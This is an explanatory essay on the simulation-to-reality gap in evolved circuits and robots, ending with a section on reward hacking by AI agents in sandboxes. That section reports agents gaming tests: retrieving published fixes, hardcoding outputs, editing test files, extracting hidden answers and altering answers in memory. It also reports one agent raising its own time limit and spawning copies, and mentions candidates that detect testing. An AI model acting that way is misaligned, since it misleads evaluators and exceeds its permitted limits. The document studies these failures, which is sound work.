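In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated a Khepera robot using measurements from the real machine. They evolved neural networks in the simulation to avoid obstacles or seek light, varying the amount of random noise, then copied the networks to the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the noise they had measured.

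Too little noise in a simulation lets a controller depend on precision that real sensors lack. Two simulated readings may differ by the same tiny amount every time, and a controller can base its decision on that difference. But Jakobi and colleagues found that too much noise allowed behaviours that scored well in simulation and could not work in reality. For example, a controller could rely on random jolts to get out of corners, then remain stuck when the real robot moves more smoothly.

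This approach still required a careful model of the robot. In 1997 Jakobi proposed the *minimal simulation*, which models only the few real features that the desired behaviour needs. The rest of the program is there only to make the simulation run, and Jakobi varied it at random from one trial to the next. He also varied the modelled features slightly, because no model of them is exact. A controller could reliably score well only if it used the modelled features and tolerated small errors in them.

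Instead of modelling a feature correctly, a programmer can make it unreliable. Suppose a simulated wall reflects light unrealistically, and a controller that exploits this earns 10 points per trial, while one that would also work in reality earns 7. If the reflections never vary, the search will select the exploit. The programmer can randomize them, without knowing how real walls reflect light, so that the exploit works in only half the trials and earns nothing in the rest. Its average then falls to 5, and the search will select the other controller. The variation has to be large, because an exploit that still worked in nine trials out of ten would average 9 points and be selected. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would be stricter.

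Jakobi tested the method on several real robots. A Khepera drove down a corridor past a lamp on one side, then had to remember which side the lamp was on and turn that way at a junction. The Sussex gantry robot, which carries a camera, had to distinguish a white triangle from a square in very uneven lighting. Thompson and colleagues had thought that simulating vision adequately would take too much computation, but Jakobi's simulation used little more than lookup tables. He also evolved a controller for walking and avoiding obstacles on an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors, whose movements would have been extremely hard to simulate in full. In all three cases, controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked on the real robot.

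These results are further evidence against Brooks's near certainty. But the method depends on the programmer choosing the right features to model. If the programmer mistakes an artifact of the simulator for a real feature, every trial will contain it and the search can exploit it. A controller also can't learn to use a real effect that the programmer has randomized, so a minimal simulation would have been poorly suited to evolving Layzell's radio.

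### Errors in every version of the simulator

The same limit applies in simulated electronics. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE at a fixed temperature of 27°C. Gordon and Bentley report that the circuits were impractical to build because they relied on extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed. Varying the temperature would have removed any dependence on exactly 27°C, but not the high currents, which were available at every temperature. Someone had to notice those currents and cap them.

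Adrian Stoica's group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had more success with evolved logic gates. The group simulated the gates under several models of the manufacturing process and a range of voltages and temperatures, and also tested how well each gate drove other components. It tested each candidate under only some of these conditions during the search, but tested the final gates under all of them. Some failed, so varying the conditions during the search was not enough by itself. The group then had chips made from designs that had been through the full set of tests, and these all worked.

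### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers now call the deliberate variation of a simulator *domain randomisation*. Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the name in 2017, when they trained a neural network to locate objects. They trained it only on simulated pictures with random colours, textures and lighting, and hoped that if the pictures varied enough, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. On real photographs it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres.

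OpenAI gave a well-known demonstration with a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block in its fingers to one requested orientation after another. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in MuJoCo, the simulator they later used for hide-and-seek. They randomized the size and weight of the block, friction, the strength of the motors, delays and sensor noise, and they pushed the block with random forces to stand in for effects the simulator lacked. They counted how many orientations the hand reached in a row, up to 50:

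| Training and test | Median successes in a row |
|---|---:|
| All randomisations, tested in simulation | 50 |
| All randomisations, tested on the real hand | 13 |
| No randomised physics, tested on the real hand | 2 |
| No randomisations, tested on the real hand | 0 |

Randomisation clearly made the difference between a useless policy and a useful one. A reality gap remained, since the same policy performed far better in simulation than on the real hand. Each policy had only ten real trials, and results varied widely between them, but the difference between 13 and 0 is large. Randomisation also required much more computation, increasing the practice the policy needed from about three simulated years to about a hundred.

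In 2019 OpenAI used a similar hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. This time a program widened the range of each random value whenever the policy performed well on the current range, so nobody had to choose the final ranges. The hand completed 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, and 20% when it needed 26. The policy also had a memory, so it could observe how the cube responded to its first movements and adjust, instead of using one cautious strategy for every cube.

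The time and hardware needed for this training have fallen sharply since then. Seo and colleagues reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that they could train a humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Thousands of simulated robots practised in parallel, with randomized physics, rough ground and sudden pushes, and the resulting policies worked on two commercial humanoids.

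Fast, athletic movement is harder. *ASAP* (He et al., 2025) notes that randomisation can produce overly cautious policies. A robot that has to stay upright on every floor from ice to rubber can't take full advantage of the floor it is on. *ASAP* improved agile movements by recording how the real robot departed from the simulation and training a correction, which requires data from outside the simulation.

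Domain randomisation works best against policies that depend on an exact value of a parameter such as friction. It also weakens tricks that need a precise sequence of events. It does not remove an error that every version of the simulator contains, such as the missing gear wear in Muratore and colleagues' simulators. Adding random forces can compensate for some omissions, but only if the missing effect resembles a random force, which a gear that always slips in one direction does not.

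### Design rules

Digital engineers mostly avoid problems with varied conditions by following synchronous design rules and staying within the manufacturer's limits. This keeps the 0s and 1s the same on every chip, even though the voltages differ.

The researchers in Tsukuba, who scored their circuits in a logic simulator, used a simpler rule and allowed no feedback loops. Without loops, a circuit's final output does not depend on which gate is faster, so once its signals settle, the circuit behaves the same way on the chip as in the simulator. The rule prevents both the kind of hardware exploitation seen in the tone discriminator and any simulator exploitation that depends on wrong gate delays.

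Such rules can exclude efficient designs. A rule requiring every signal to follow a clock would have excluded the 32-bit robot controller, whose designers let evolution decide which signals to clock. The resulting controller used a mixture of clocked and unclocked signals, and Thompson and colleagues attribute its remarkable efficiency partly to this freedom.

Stricter rules exclude more designs. Some researchers let evolution combine only large ready-made units, such as adders and sine-wave generators, because this leaves fewer possibilities to search. Gordon and Bentley point out that an expert then has to choose suitable units, and evolution can't produce any design that requires changing the units internally. Thompson also argued that large units may make the search harder, because adding or removing one changes the circuit's behaviour more drastically than changing a single gate.

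But a restricted search can still find unconventional designs. Miller and colleagues evolved circuits from ordinary logic gates in a simulator, with signals passing only forward. Given the whole multiplication table, the search found two-bit and three-bit multipliers much more compact than conventional designs. These multipliers used combinations of gates that standard algebraic methods do not cover, and none relied on unusual physical effects.

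Design rules do not fix a faulty score or an incomplete set of tests. A clocked circuit can have memory, so it could have exploited the rising sweep in the Heidelberg experiments by counting clock ticks. A rule against memory would have stopped this, as shuffling did, but would also exclude any circuit that needs memory for its task.

It also matters whether a rule permits only known safe designs or forbids known bad ones, because forbidding one exploit leaves all the undiscovered ones available. The digital rules permit only designs whose behaviour the manufacturer can guarantee. The physicists who worked with William Punch instead forbade overlapping carbon atoms, and the search then produced solutions that broke a different physical law.

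### Proofs and the hardware under them

A program can sometimes use a circuit's logic to construct a *formal proof* that the output is right for every possible input, even when there are too many to test. This is attractive for spacecraft, where engineers do not yet trust evolution with critical controls because they have no good way to validate the results. Gordon and Bentley mention Greenwood and Song's proposal to combine evolution with formal verification for this purpose.

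Such a proof would catch a multiplier that works only on the lines of the table it was tested on. But it applies to a mathematical model of the circuit, so someone still has to establish that the chip behaves like the model. If the model consists of ideal gates, the proof doesn't cover overheating or a clock that runs too fast. Even a well-designed clocked chip occasionally departs from its model. When an outside signal changes at almost the same moment as the clock ticks, a memory element can hover between 0 and 1 for longer than the designer allowed. Extra stages make this extremely rare but not impossible.

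The proof also assumes that the specification is right. A proof could correctly show that the evolved radio scores highly on Layzell's formula, but it would not show that the circuit works as an oscillator.

Programmers assume that reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that in many memory chips, repeatedly activating the same row of cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can therefore use permitted reads to change data that it has no permission to write. Even a logically valid proof that it can't do so may have a false conclusion for those modules. Refreshing the rows more often makes the errors rarer, but it slows the memory and uses more power.

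## Does testing in both simulation and hardware avoid both failures?

Requiring a circuit to work both in a simulator and on a chip might weed out both kinds of exploit, because simulators and chips usually go wrong in different ways. A circuit that relies on a stray capacitance should fail in a simulator that leaves it out, and one that relies on a simulator bug should fail on a chip. Testing only on several chips, or only in several simulators, can miss these exploits because all of them may share the same flaw.

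Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried combining simulation and hardware tests after running into both failures. Some circuits the group evolved in simulation did not work on a real chip, and some it evolved on the chip did not work in simulation. *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, 2000) proposed using both kinds of test within one search.

### Why a chip and its simulation disagree

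Part of the disagreement comes from the simulation. Its makers may have simplified the transistor models to save computing time, or may not know exactly how the factory made the chip. The simulator also needs starting conditions, such as any charge already on a transistor, and may be unable to solve its equations without them.

Tests on a chip have errors too. Measuring equipment draws some current from the circuit, and sampling can distort the signals. The candidates also take turns on the same chip, so charge left by one circuit can affect the next, which cannot happen between simulated candidates. Stoica and colleagues saw circuits do well in the rapid series of tests during a search but worse when tested alone. This happened particularly with circuits that left a transistor's control terminal unconnected, so that it kept whatever charge it had.

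### Four ways to evolve an AND gate

The group compared the methods by evolving an AND gate on one cell of a programmable chip. The cell has eight transistors and 24 electronic switches that determine how they connect. The same string of bits could configure the real cell or define the circuit in the simulator, SPICE, so the group could score any candidate on the chip or in simulation. Each search ran for 30 generations of 30 circuits.

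The group ran about 20 searches in simulation alone and discusses the two best circuits from a final generation. One also worked on the chip, but the other, which scored higher in simulation, did not give a satisfactory output there. The group also ran about 20 searches on the chip alone. The winner it presents gave the right output on the chip but not in SPICE.

It then tried two mixed schemes, with five runs of each. In *combined* evaluation, every circuit was tested both on the chip and in simulation and received the average of the two scores. In *complementary* evaluation, each circuit went through only one test, with a 50% chance of either. A circuit that works only on the chip may score well under this scheme, but its offspring will probably be tested in simulation within a generation or two. Under both schemes, the six best circuits of the last generation behaved similarly on the chip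 and in simulation.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Stoica and colleagues do not report how many of the roughly 40 unmixed runs produced a circuit that worked in both simulation and hardware. One of the two simulated circuits did, so such circuits may not have been rare. The best six circuits in a small population are also often closely related, so six successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The reasoning behind the method is more persuasive than the experiment, because selection clearly favours circuits that pass both tests over those that pass only one.

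### How the mixture changes what wins

Averaging the two scores can still favour the wrong circuit, because a high score on the chip can make up for a poor one in simulation. Using the lower score instead, as Thompson and Layzell did with their four chips, would prevent this.

In the complementary scheme, a circuit that works only on the chip has a 50% chance of a perfect score in the last generation, so an engineer who took the highest scorer could easily pick it. The group avoided this by running its best circuits through both tests at the end.

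Complementary evaluation needs half as many tests as combined evaluation, and engineers can save more time by sending most candidates to the faster test. If a simulation takes 10 seconds, simulating all 900 candidates takes two and a half hours. If a chip test takes 0.1 seconds, sending 90% of the candidates to the chip and simulating the rest cuts this to about 16 minutes.

But that also changes which circuits the search favours. A circuit that scores 1.0 on the chip and 0 in simulation would now average 0.9 over many tests, while one that scores 0.7 in both would still average 0.7. The search would tend to keep the circuit that fails in simulation, which the mixture was supposed to prevent. Stoica and colleagues suggest the proportion could vary during the search, so an engineer might start with mostly fast tests and make the mixture more even towards the end.

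### Rewarding disagreement

The group also tried the opposite, rewarding circuits that work on the chip but fail in simulation. One formula divided the chip score by the simulation score, and another added the chip score to the inverse of the simulation score. In preliminary experiments, the resulting circuits worked on the chip but not in SPICE.

A search like this looks for the effects that Thompson valued, which exist in silicon but not in the model. However, the formulas could favor a circuit that performs worse on the chip. A circuit that scores 0.9 on the chip and 0.1 in simulation has a ratio of 9. One that scores 0.3 on the chip and 0.01 in simulation has a ratio of 30, so the search would prefer it. Requiring a minimum score on the chip would prevent this.

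Rewarding disagreement could also help engineers test a simulator. If they reversed the ratio, the search would favor circuits that work in simulation and fail on the chip, and each one would point to an error in the simulator. Engineers could then correct some errors before searching for a useful design.

### From programmable chips to permanent ones

Complementary evaluation still requires testing many of the candidates on real hardware, which is practical with a programmable chip but not when a factory has to make a new chip for each design. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues described a gate that they evolved only in simulation and then had made in silicon. They reported that no one had previously manufactured a custom chip with an evolved circuit layout.

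The gate works as a NOR when the supply is 1.8 volts and as a NAND when it is 3.3 volts. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.) The evolved circuit is more compact than the usual design, which includes both gates and switches between them. Measurements on the finished chip agreed very well with the simulation.

This success owed much to the group's earlier failures. One OR gate had produced the right outputs when its inputs changed in a fixed order, but some of its transitions were very slow when the group tried every possible change. An AND gate worked with a capacitor attached to its output but gave a weaker signal when driving a copy of itself. A NAND gate worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but failed when they changed over seconds, because it relied on charge that leaked away while the inputs stayed still.

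For the new gate, the group therefore simulated every input change that should alter the output and ran each test longer. It also restricted inputs to the transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no current, so that one gate could drive another. In earlier experiments, this restriction had cut the time needed to evolve such gates almost tenfold.

No candidate ran on hardware during the search, so the finished chip is evidence for thorough tests and a good simulator, not for mixed testing. By then the group also used "mixtrinsic" to describe combining different simulations, such as a fast model for most candidates and the manufacturer's detailed model for a few. This saves time, but it cannot expose an error that all the models share.

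### Learning where a simulator is right

A real robot can't test half the candidates in a long search either. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed a method that needs far fewer real trials. They suggested that the reality gap reflects a conflict between how well a solution performs in simulation and how well it transfers to reality. Their program searches for solutions that do well on both, and uses a few trials on the robot to estimate where the simulator is reliable.

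*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), a shorter introduction to the method, describes an experiment with a four-legged robot. The robot has eight motors, but only two numbers define each gait. One sets the position around which the legs swing, and the other sets how far they swing. The score is the distance the robot covers in 10 seconds.

The researchers first ran ten searches in simulation alone. The winners covered 1,294 millimetres on average in simulation but only 411 on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 425, so some transferred much better than others.

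Because only two numbers define a gait, the researchers could map nearly all the possible gaits. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main groups of good gaits, while the real one seemed to have only one important group. The good gaits on the two maps overlapped in a small region, where many covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to find a good gait if the search stayed in that region.

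A *transferability function* gives each candidate a score for how closely its simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. Measuring the whole function would take thousands of trials, so the program estimates it from a few. It compares candidates with the gaits already tried on the robot, using three features of the simulated gait: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre, and the direction the robot faces at the end. A candidate's estimated score is the average of the scores of the tried gaits, with more similar gaits given more weight.

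Predicting transferability can be much easier than predicting distance. Simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. To reject a gait with this problem, a program only needs to learn that gaits that bounce above a certain height do not transfer. Predicting how far the robot will walk would require it to learn much of the physics that the simulator already contains.

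The search ran for 200 generations of 40 gaits each and scored every gait on simulated distance and predicted transferability. Every 20 generations, the researchers picked the gait that differed most from the others, tested it on the real robot, and updated the predictor, for about ten real trials in all. At the end, they chose the gait that travelled farthest in simulation among those with predicted transferability above a set threshold.

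These gaits covered about the same distance on the robot as in simulation. They also carried the robot further than gaits from the other methods Mouret and colleagues tried, including 20 direct trials on the robot and a simulated search followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot. Each method had at least ten runs, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A second experiment, based on Jakobi's corridor task, gave similar results.

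The walking task was easy, with only two numbers to choose and many good solutions. The method also missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. It may have rejected very good real gaits because the simulator could not reproduce them.

Because the predictor learned from about ten trials, a search through thousands of simulated gaits may find one that it wrongly predicts will transfer. The researchers chose the test gaits for being unusual, so the winning gait may not have been among them. It therefore needs a trial on the real robot before anyone relies on it.

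### Correcting the simulator

Instead of avoiding the regions where a simulator is wrong, engineers can use real data to correct it. *ASAP*, the method for agile humanoid movements, works this way. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that a more detailed simulator is rarely enough by itself, and gives a general formula for a learned correction:

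real movement ≈ simulated movement + learned correction

Mouret and colleagues doubted that such corrections could capture everything. For instance, they thought an algorithm was unlikely to discover a good model of flowing water inside a simulator built for rigid bodies. More recent methods try to be accurate only for the movements that a particular robot makes.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, tested such a method on a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained a walking policy in simulation and recorded 64 four-second walks on the real robot, just over four minutes of data. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the simulator until the policy's simulated movements resembled the recorded ones, and they trained the policy further in the adjusted simulator.

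A simulated walk and a real one soon fall out of step, so comparing them moment by moment can be misleading. Dao and Fern compared all the values that occurred during the walks, ignoring their order. For each joint, they sorted the real readings x and the simulated readings y by size and added up the differences:

W = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

If a real joint passes through 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated one through 34, 12 and 20, sorting both sets of readings pairs 10 with 12, 20 with 20 and 30 with 34. The total difference is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 degrees, regardless of the order in which the readings came. The comparison also covered the joints' speeds and the policy's commands, after all the values were put on a common scale. For the correction, each joint had a small neural network that added or removed some turning force.

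In one test, they tied a spring to a rear leg of the real robot without entering the spring's stiffness into the simulator. The original policy drifted by more than two metres in some trials, and it failed completely when walking sideways in one direction. After retraining, it could walk in every direction they tried, with errors of less than half a metre.

Dao and Fern also trained the robot to walk on its hind legs. Before the correction, it drifted 1.2 metres forward when told to walk two metres to one side. After the correction, it drifted only 0.2 metres. Turning in one direction got slightly worse, because the robot now drifted 0.25 metres when it had not drifted before. They measured the distances by hand and appear to report one result per command, so small changes mean little, but the large improvements are convincing.

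Corrections like these let a search use real effects that the engineers did not model. Once the simulator includes the spring's pull, the policy can learn to work with it, whereas the transferability approach would avoid movements that the spring changes. But the policy may then depend on the spring and could walk badly on another Go2 without one, much as Thompson's circuit lost performance on a second chip.

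### When the correction is wrong

Correcting the simulator does not always improve it. Dao and Fern tested an older correction method, which compares movements one time step at a time, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. The method sometimes widened the gap between the two simulators, and the retrained policies performed worse than the originals. The corrections looked accurate over one step but became unreliable over a whole walk.

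The method also failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The recordings therefore lacked the most important situation, successful backward walking, and a correction can only describe situations that appear in the data. The corrected simulator did not reproduce the fall, and policies retrained in it kept falling on the real robot.

Adding recordings of falls would not necessarily help. Falls vary a great deal, and the algorithm that adjusts the simulator is itself an optimizer. Dao and Fern point out that it could match the recordings by making the simulated robot fall for any reason, however implausible. That would be a fault in how the adjustments are scored, and further training would then teach the robot to cope with a problem it does not have.

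*HumanoidNDM* (2026) argues that simulator corrections are risky outside the conditions in their data and too slow to update while a robot is working. It proposes training a neural network directly on real recordings to model the robot's dynamics. This stays closer to the real robot, but a learned model can also be wrong where it has little data, as Ha and Schmidhuber's imitation of Doom was.

### What can still pass both tests

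Testing in both makes many exploits much harder, but it does not completely remove the two failures. It helps mainly because a chip's errors and a simulator's errors often have different causes. In the earlier worked example, averaging two scores with independent errors would raise the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 from 2.29 to about 2.65. A perfect evaluator would reach 3.24, so a substantial shortfall remains even in this favourable case.

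The errors in the two tests are not fully independent, because the same people usually design both. The OR gate with slow transitions would probably have passed both tests if the chip and the simulator had received the same inputs in the same order. The NAND gate that relied on stored charge could do well in both tests if each lasted only microseconds. Engineers can avoid this by varying the inputs and durations, but only if they think of the condition that matters.

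Both tests may also include something that will be missing when the design is used. Bird and Layzell were right to add their oscilloscope's resistance to the simulation, since this made the simulator match the laboratory. But a circuit could then pass both tests and still fail without an oscilloscope attached. Agreement between the tests is useful only if both also match the conditions of use.

A scoring fault survives both tests because they normally use the same scoring formula. Sims's falling towers would score well in both, and a more accurate simulator would only predict their fall more precisely. A candidate that can recognise when it is being tested may also pass both.

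The strictest form of mixed testing runs every candidate in both simulation and hardware, takes the lower score, and varies the conditions. It would eliminate most of the hardware and simulator exploits described so far, including the twitching swimmers and the circuits that needed one particular chip. It would not fix faults in the score, and it would be too slow or expensive for many searches.

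### The cost of rejecting useful physics

Such a strict search would also have eliminated Thompson's original tone discriminator, because that circuit never worked in simulation. Its first ancestor to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as the circuit before it, so a logic simulator would not have rewarded that response.

This would have defeated Thompson's purpose in using real hardware, which was to let evolution use whatever the silicon could do. He didn't think anyone needed to understand a circuit fully as long as it worked reliably under the required range of conditions.

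Stoica and colleagues wanted circuits that engineers could analyse. They worked at a space laboratory, where testing a device under every combination of temperature, radiation and supply voltage would be practical only for simple circuits. If a circuit also works in simulation, engineers can study its behaviour in conditions they did not test during the search. Stoica and colleagues also expected circuits from mixed testing to be easier to patent, because the designs would not depend on one manufacturing process.

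Mixed testing makes analysis of an evolved circuit more likely to succeed, but a simulation at the end of a hardware search can sometimes provide the same confidence in the circuit. Thompson and Layzell's second tone discriminator evolved entirely on hardware and still worked in a digital simulator afterwards. This result suggests that a claim from the same year, that only mixed testing can provide both insight into an evolved circuit and confidence in it, is too strong.

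The choice therefore depends on how the result will be used. A company that evolves a separate circuit for each chip loses little by letting each circuit use its chip's quirks. A space agency that needs to predict a circuit's behaviour at temperatures it cannot easily test has good reason to give up some efficiency. The table shows which exploits remain possible under each regime. Under all of them, candidates can still exploit scoring faults or detect that they are being tested.

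| Regime | Hardware effects that can get through | Simulator errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| One real device | Any effect present in the test | None |
| Several real devices in varied conditions | Effects common to all the tests | None |
| One simulator | Only effects that the simulator includes | Any error that raises the score |
| Many varied simulators | Only effects that the simulators include | Errors common to most versions |
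| Simulator and hardware, average score | Effects that raise the hardware score enough to offset a poor simulation score | Errors that raise the simulation score enough to offset a poor hardware score |
| Simulator or hardware, chosen at random | Effects in candidates that happen to get hardware tests | Errors in candidates that happen to get simulated tests |
| Simulator and hardware, lower score | Effects that the simulator also includes | Errors that the hardware test fails to expose |
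| Simulator with a transferability predictor | Effects that the simulator also includes | Errors that the predictor misses |
| Simulator corrected with real data | Effects in the simulator or the data, including quirks of one robot | Errors in situations that the data do not cover, or that the correction adds |

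## Which of the two failures appears when AI agents are trained in sandboxes?

A sandbox for AI agents combines simulation and reality in one test, whereas the mixed tests at JPL ran each circuit either in a simulator or on a chip, and the engineers always knew which. In a sandbox, the tasks, users and outside services are usually simulated, but the agent's commands run on a real computer and sometimes reach a real network. Agents can therefore exploit errors in the simulation, as Sims's creatures did, or real features of the machine that the designers overlooked, as Layzell's radio did. Both have happened, often together with scoring faults.

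Suppose a company trains an agent to repair the software of online shops in a sandbox that holds a copy of one shop's code and a fake payment service that accepts any card number. If the agent completes a purchase with a card number of all zeros, it has exploited the simulator, because a real bank would refuse the card. It could also exploit the real computer by copying answers from a file an earlier test left on the disk. If the score is the share of remaining tests that pass, the agent can exploit that too by deleting the tests it fails.

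AI researchers call all of this *reward hacking*. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in reinforcement learning. The term does not show which part of the evaluator needs repair.

Reinforcement learning optimizes the agent, but the agent often acts as an optimizer too. It writes a program, runs the tests, and changes the program until they pass. The agent can find an exploit within a single attempt, and training can then make it more likely to use that exploit again.

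### Errors in the imitation

Dharna and colleagues describe a case of simulator exploitation from 2019, when researchers trained agents to command units in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over, and its fighting earned the agents their reward even though they hadn't learned to command an army.

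Coding tests can contain similar errors. Their makers often take a bug that programmers have already fixed, restore the code to its earlier state, and ask the agent to repair it. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-agent company Poolside, describes how the company's own agent found the repair in the project's record of past changes, which the test files still contained. This is simulator exploitation, because when a bug is new, the project's record does not yet contain the repair.

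After Poolside removed the record, it found further exploits, and it could not stop the deepest of them by repairing the benchmark alone. A coding agent needs a terminal and web search for its work, but it can also use them to look for published answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs and judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. A programmer would be right to use a published repair, but when the agent does so, its score overstates how well it would do on a bug that nobody has fixed.

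Other exploits of coding tests are scoring faults. If a test checks that a program turns 3 and 4 into 12, an agent can write a program that recognises this input and returns 12 without multiplying. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark in which agents can easily do this or edit the test files. They looked for such behaviour using tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little, which is a little surprising because they are the usual remedy for programs that fit only the known tests. As with other scoring faults, a more realistic sandbox would not prevent these exploits.

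### Environments that a language model imitates

Developers can also use a language model to simulate the whole environment. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, gives several reasons for avoiding real websites and programs during training. Each step is slow and costly, there are too few tasks, and web pages that change can produce false rewards. Some actions, such as deleting an item on a live site, cannot be undone.

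Their system, DreamGym, replaces the website with a model that works entirely in text. When the agent acts, the model receives the task, the history so far and a few similar steps from past recordings. It generates reasoning about the action's consequences, then a description of what the agent would see next. In a shopping task, this description is a plain list of the items on the page, without the underlying code. The model also assigns the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It also generates harder versions of tasks that the agent sometimes fails.

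Agents trained in DreamGym did well outside it. On WebArena, a set of web tasks where reinforcement learning is otherwise impractical, they beat every method in the comparison by over 30%. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive, they matched agents that had trained there. Agents that started in DreamGym and finished their training in the target environment performed over 40% better than agents trained only in the target environment, and used less than a tenth as much data from it.

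These are good results, but WebArena's websites are also copies that researchers run for testing. An agent that moves from DreamGym to WebArena moves from a rough imitation to a better one, so its success there is only indirect evidence about live websites.

Chen and colleagues argue that training does not need a perfectly realistic environment as long as the experience is varied, informative and consistent about cause and effect. Jakobi's minimal simulations partly support this, but he deliberately made the unrealistic parts of his simulator unreliable, while a language model used as a simulator may make the same mistake every time. DreamGym also adds its own simulated episodes to the recordings it consults, so one wrong prediction could lead to more like it.

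The model's second job, giving the reward, may be the more vulnerable one. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second model labelled them accordingly. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a language model answer unsafely. It filled its archive with odd prompts whose safe answers the scoring model misread as unsafe.

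Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such errors did not dominate DreamGym's training. A longer search against the same model could still find them, as happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's imitation of Doom.

### How much can cheating change a measurement?

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks of different lengths to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

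METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would mean it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

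None of the three methods shows what the model could do without cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes gives the same credit for copying an answer as for working it out. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

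METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's figures do not separate errors in the simulation from exploits of the real computer, but they show that an evaluator's faults can matter more than the differences between the models being compared.

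### Exploiting the real computer

An agent's program runs on a machine with memory, files and a clock, which the designers of a test may not fully account for. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. Each program is meant only to take an input and return an output, which an evaluator compares with the correct answer, but the program and the evaluator run on the same computer. One of the researchers told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the correct answer was in memory and altered it to make the task easier.

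This resembles hardware exploitation, although the overlooked effect is in software. Describing a program only by its input and output leaves out the shared memory, just as a logic diagram leaves out stray capacitance. The effect is real on the test machine, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants a new result.

The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When one took too long, the system similarly tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, its program kept launching new copies of itself until it crashed.

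### Programs for graphics chips

The closest modern equivalent of Thompson's experiments is the search for faster programs for GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the computing for AI. Engineers call these small programs *kernels*. The evaluator runs each candidate kernel on a real GPU, checks its answers and measures its speed, so the evaluation is intrinsic.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quoted the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that the system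 had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases the exploit let it avoid the check for correct answers, so a kernel could be rated as fast without computing the right result.

Sakana later introduced a stricter benchmark with more varied tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The paper criticizes existing benchmarks for having loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions.

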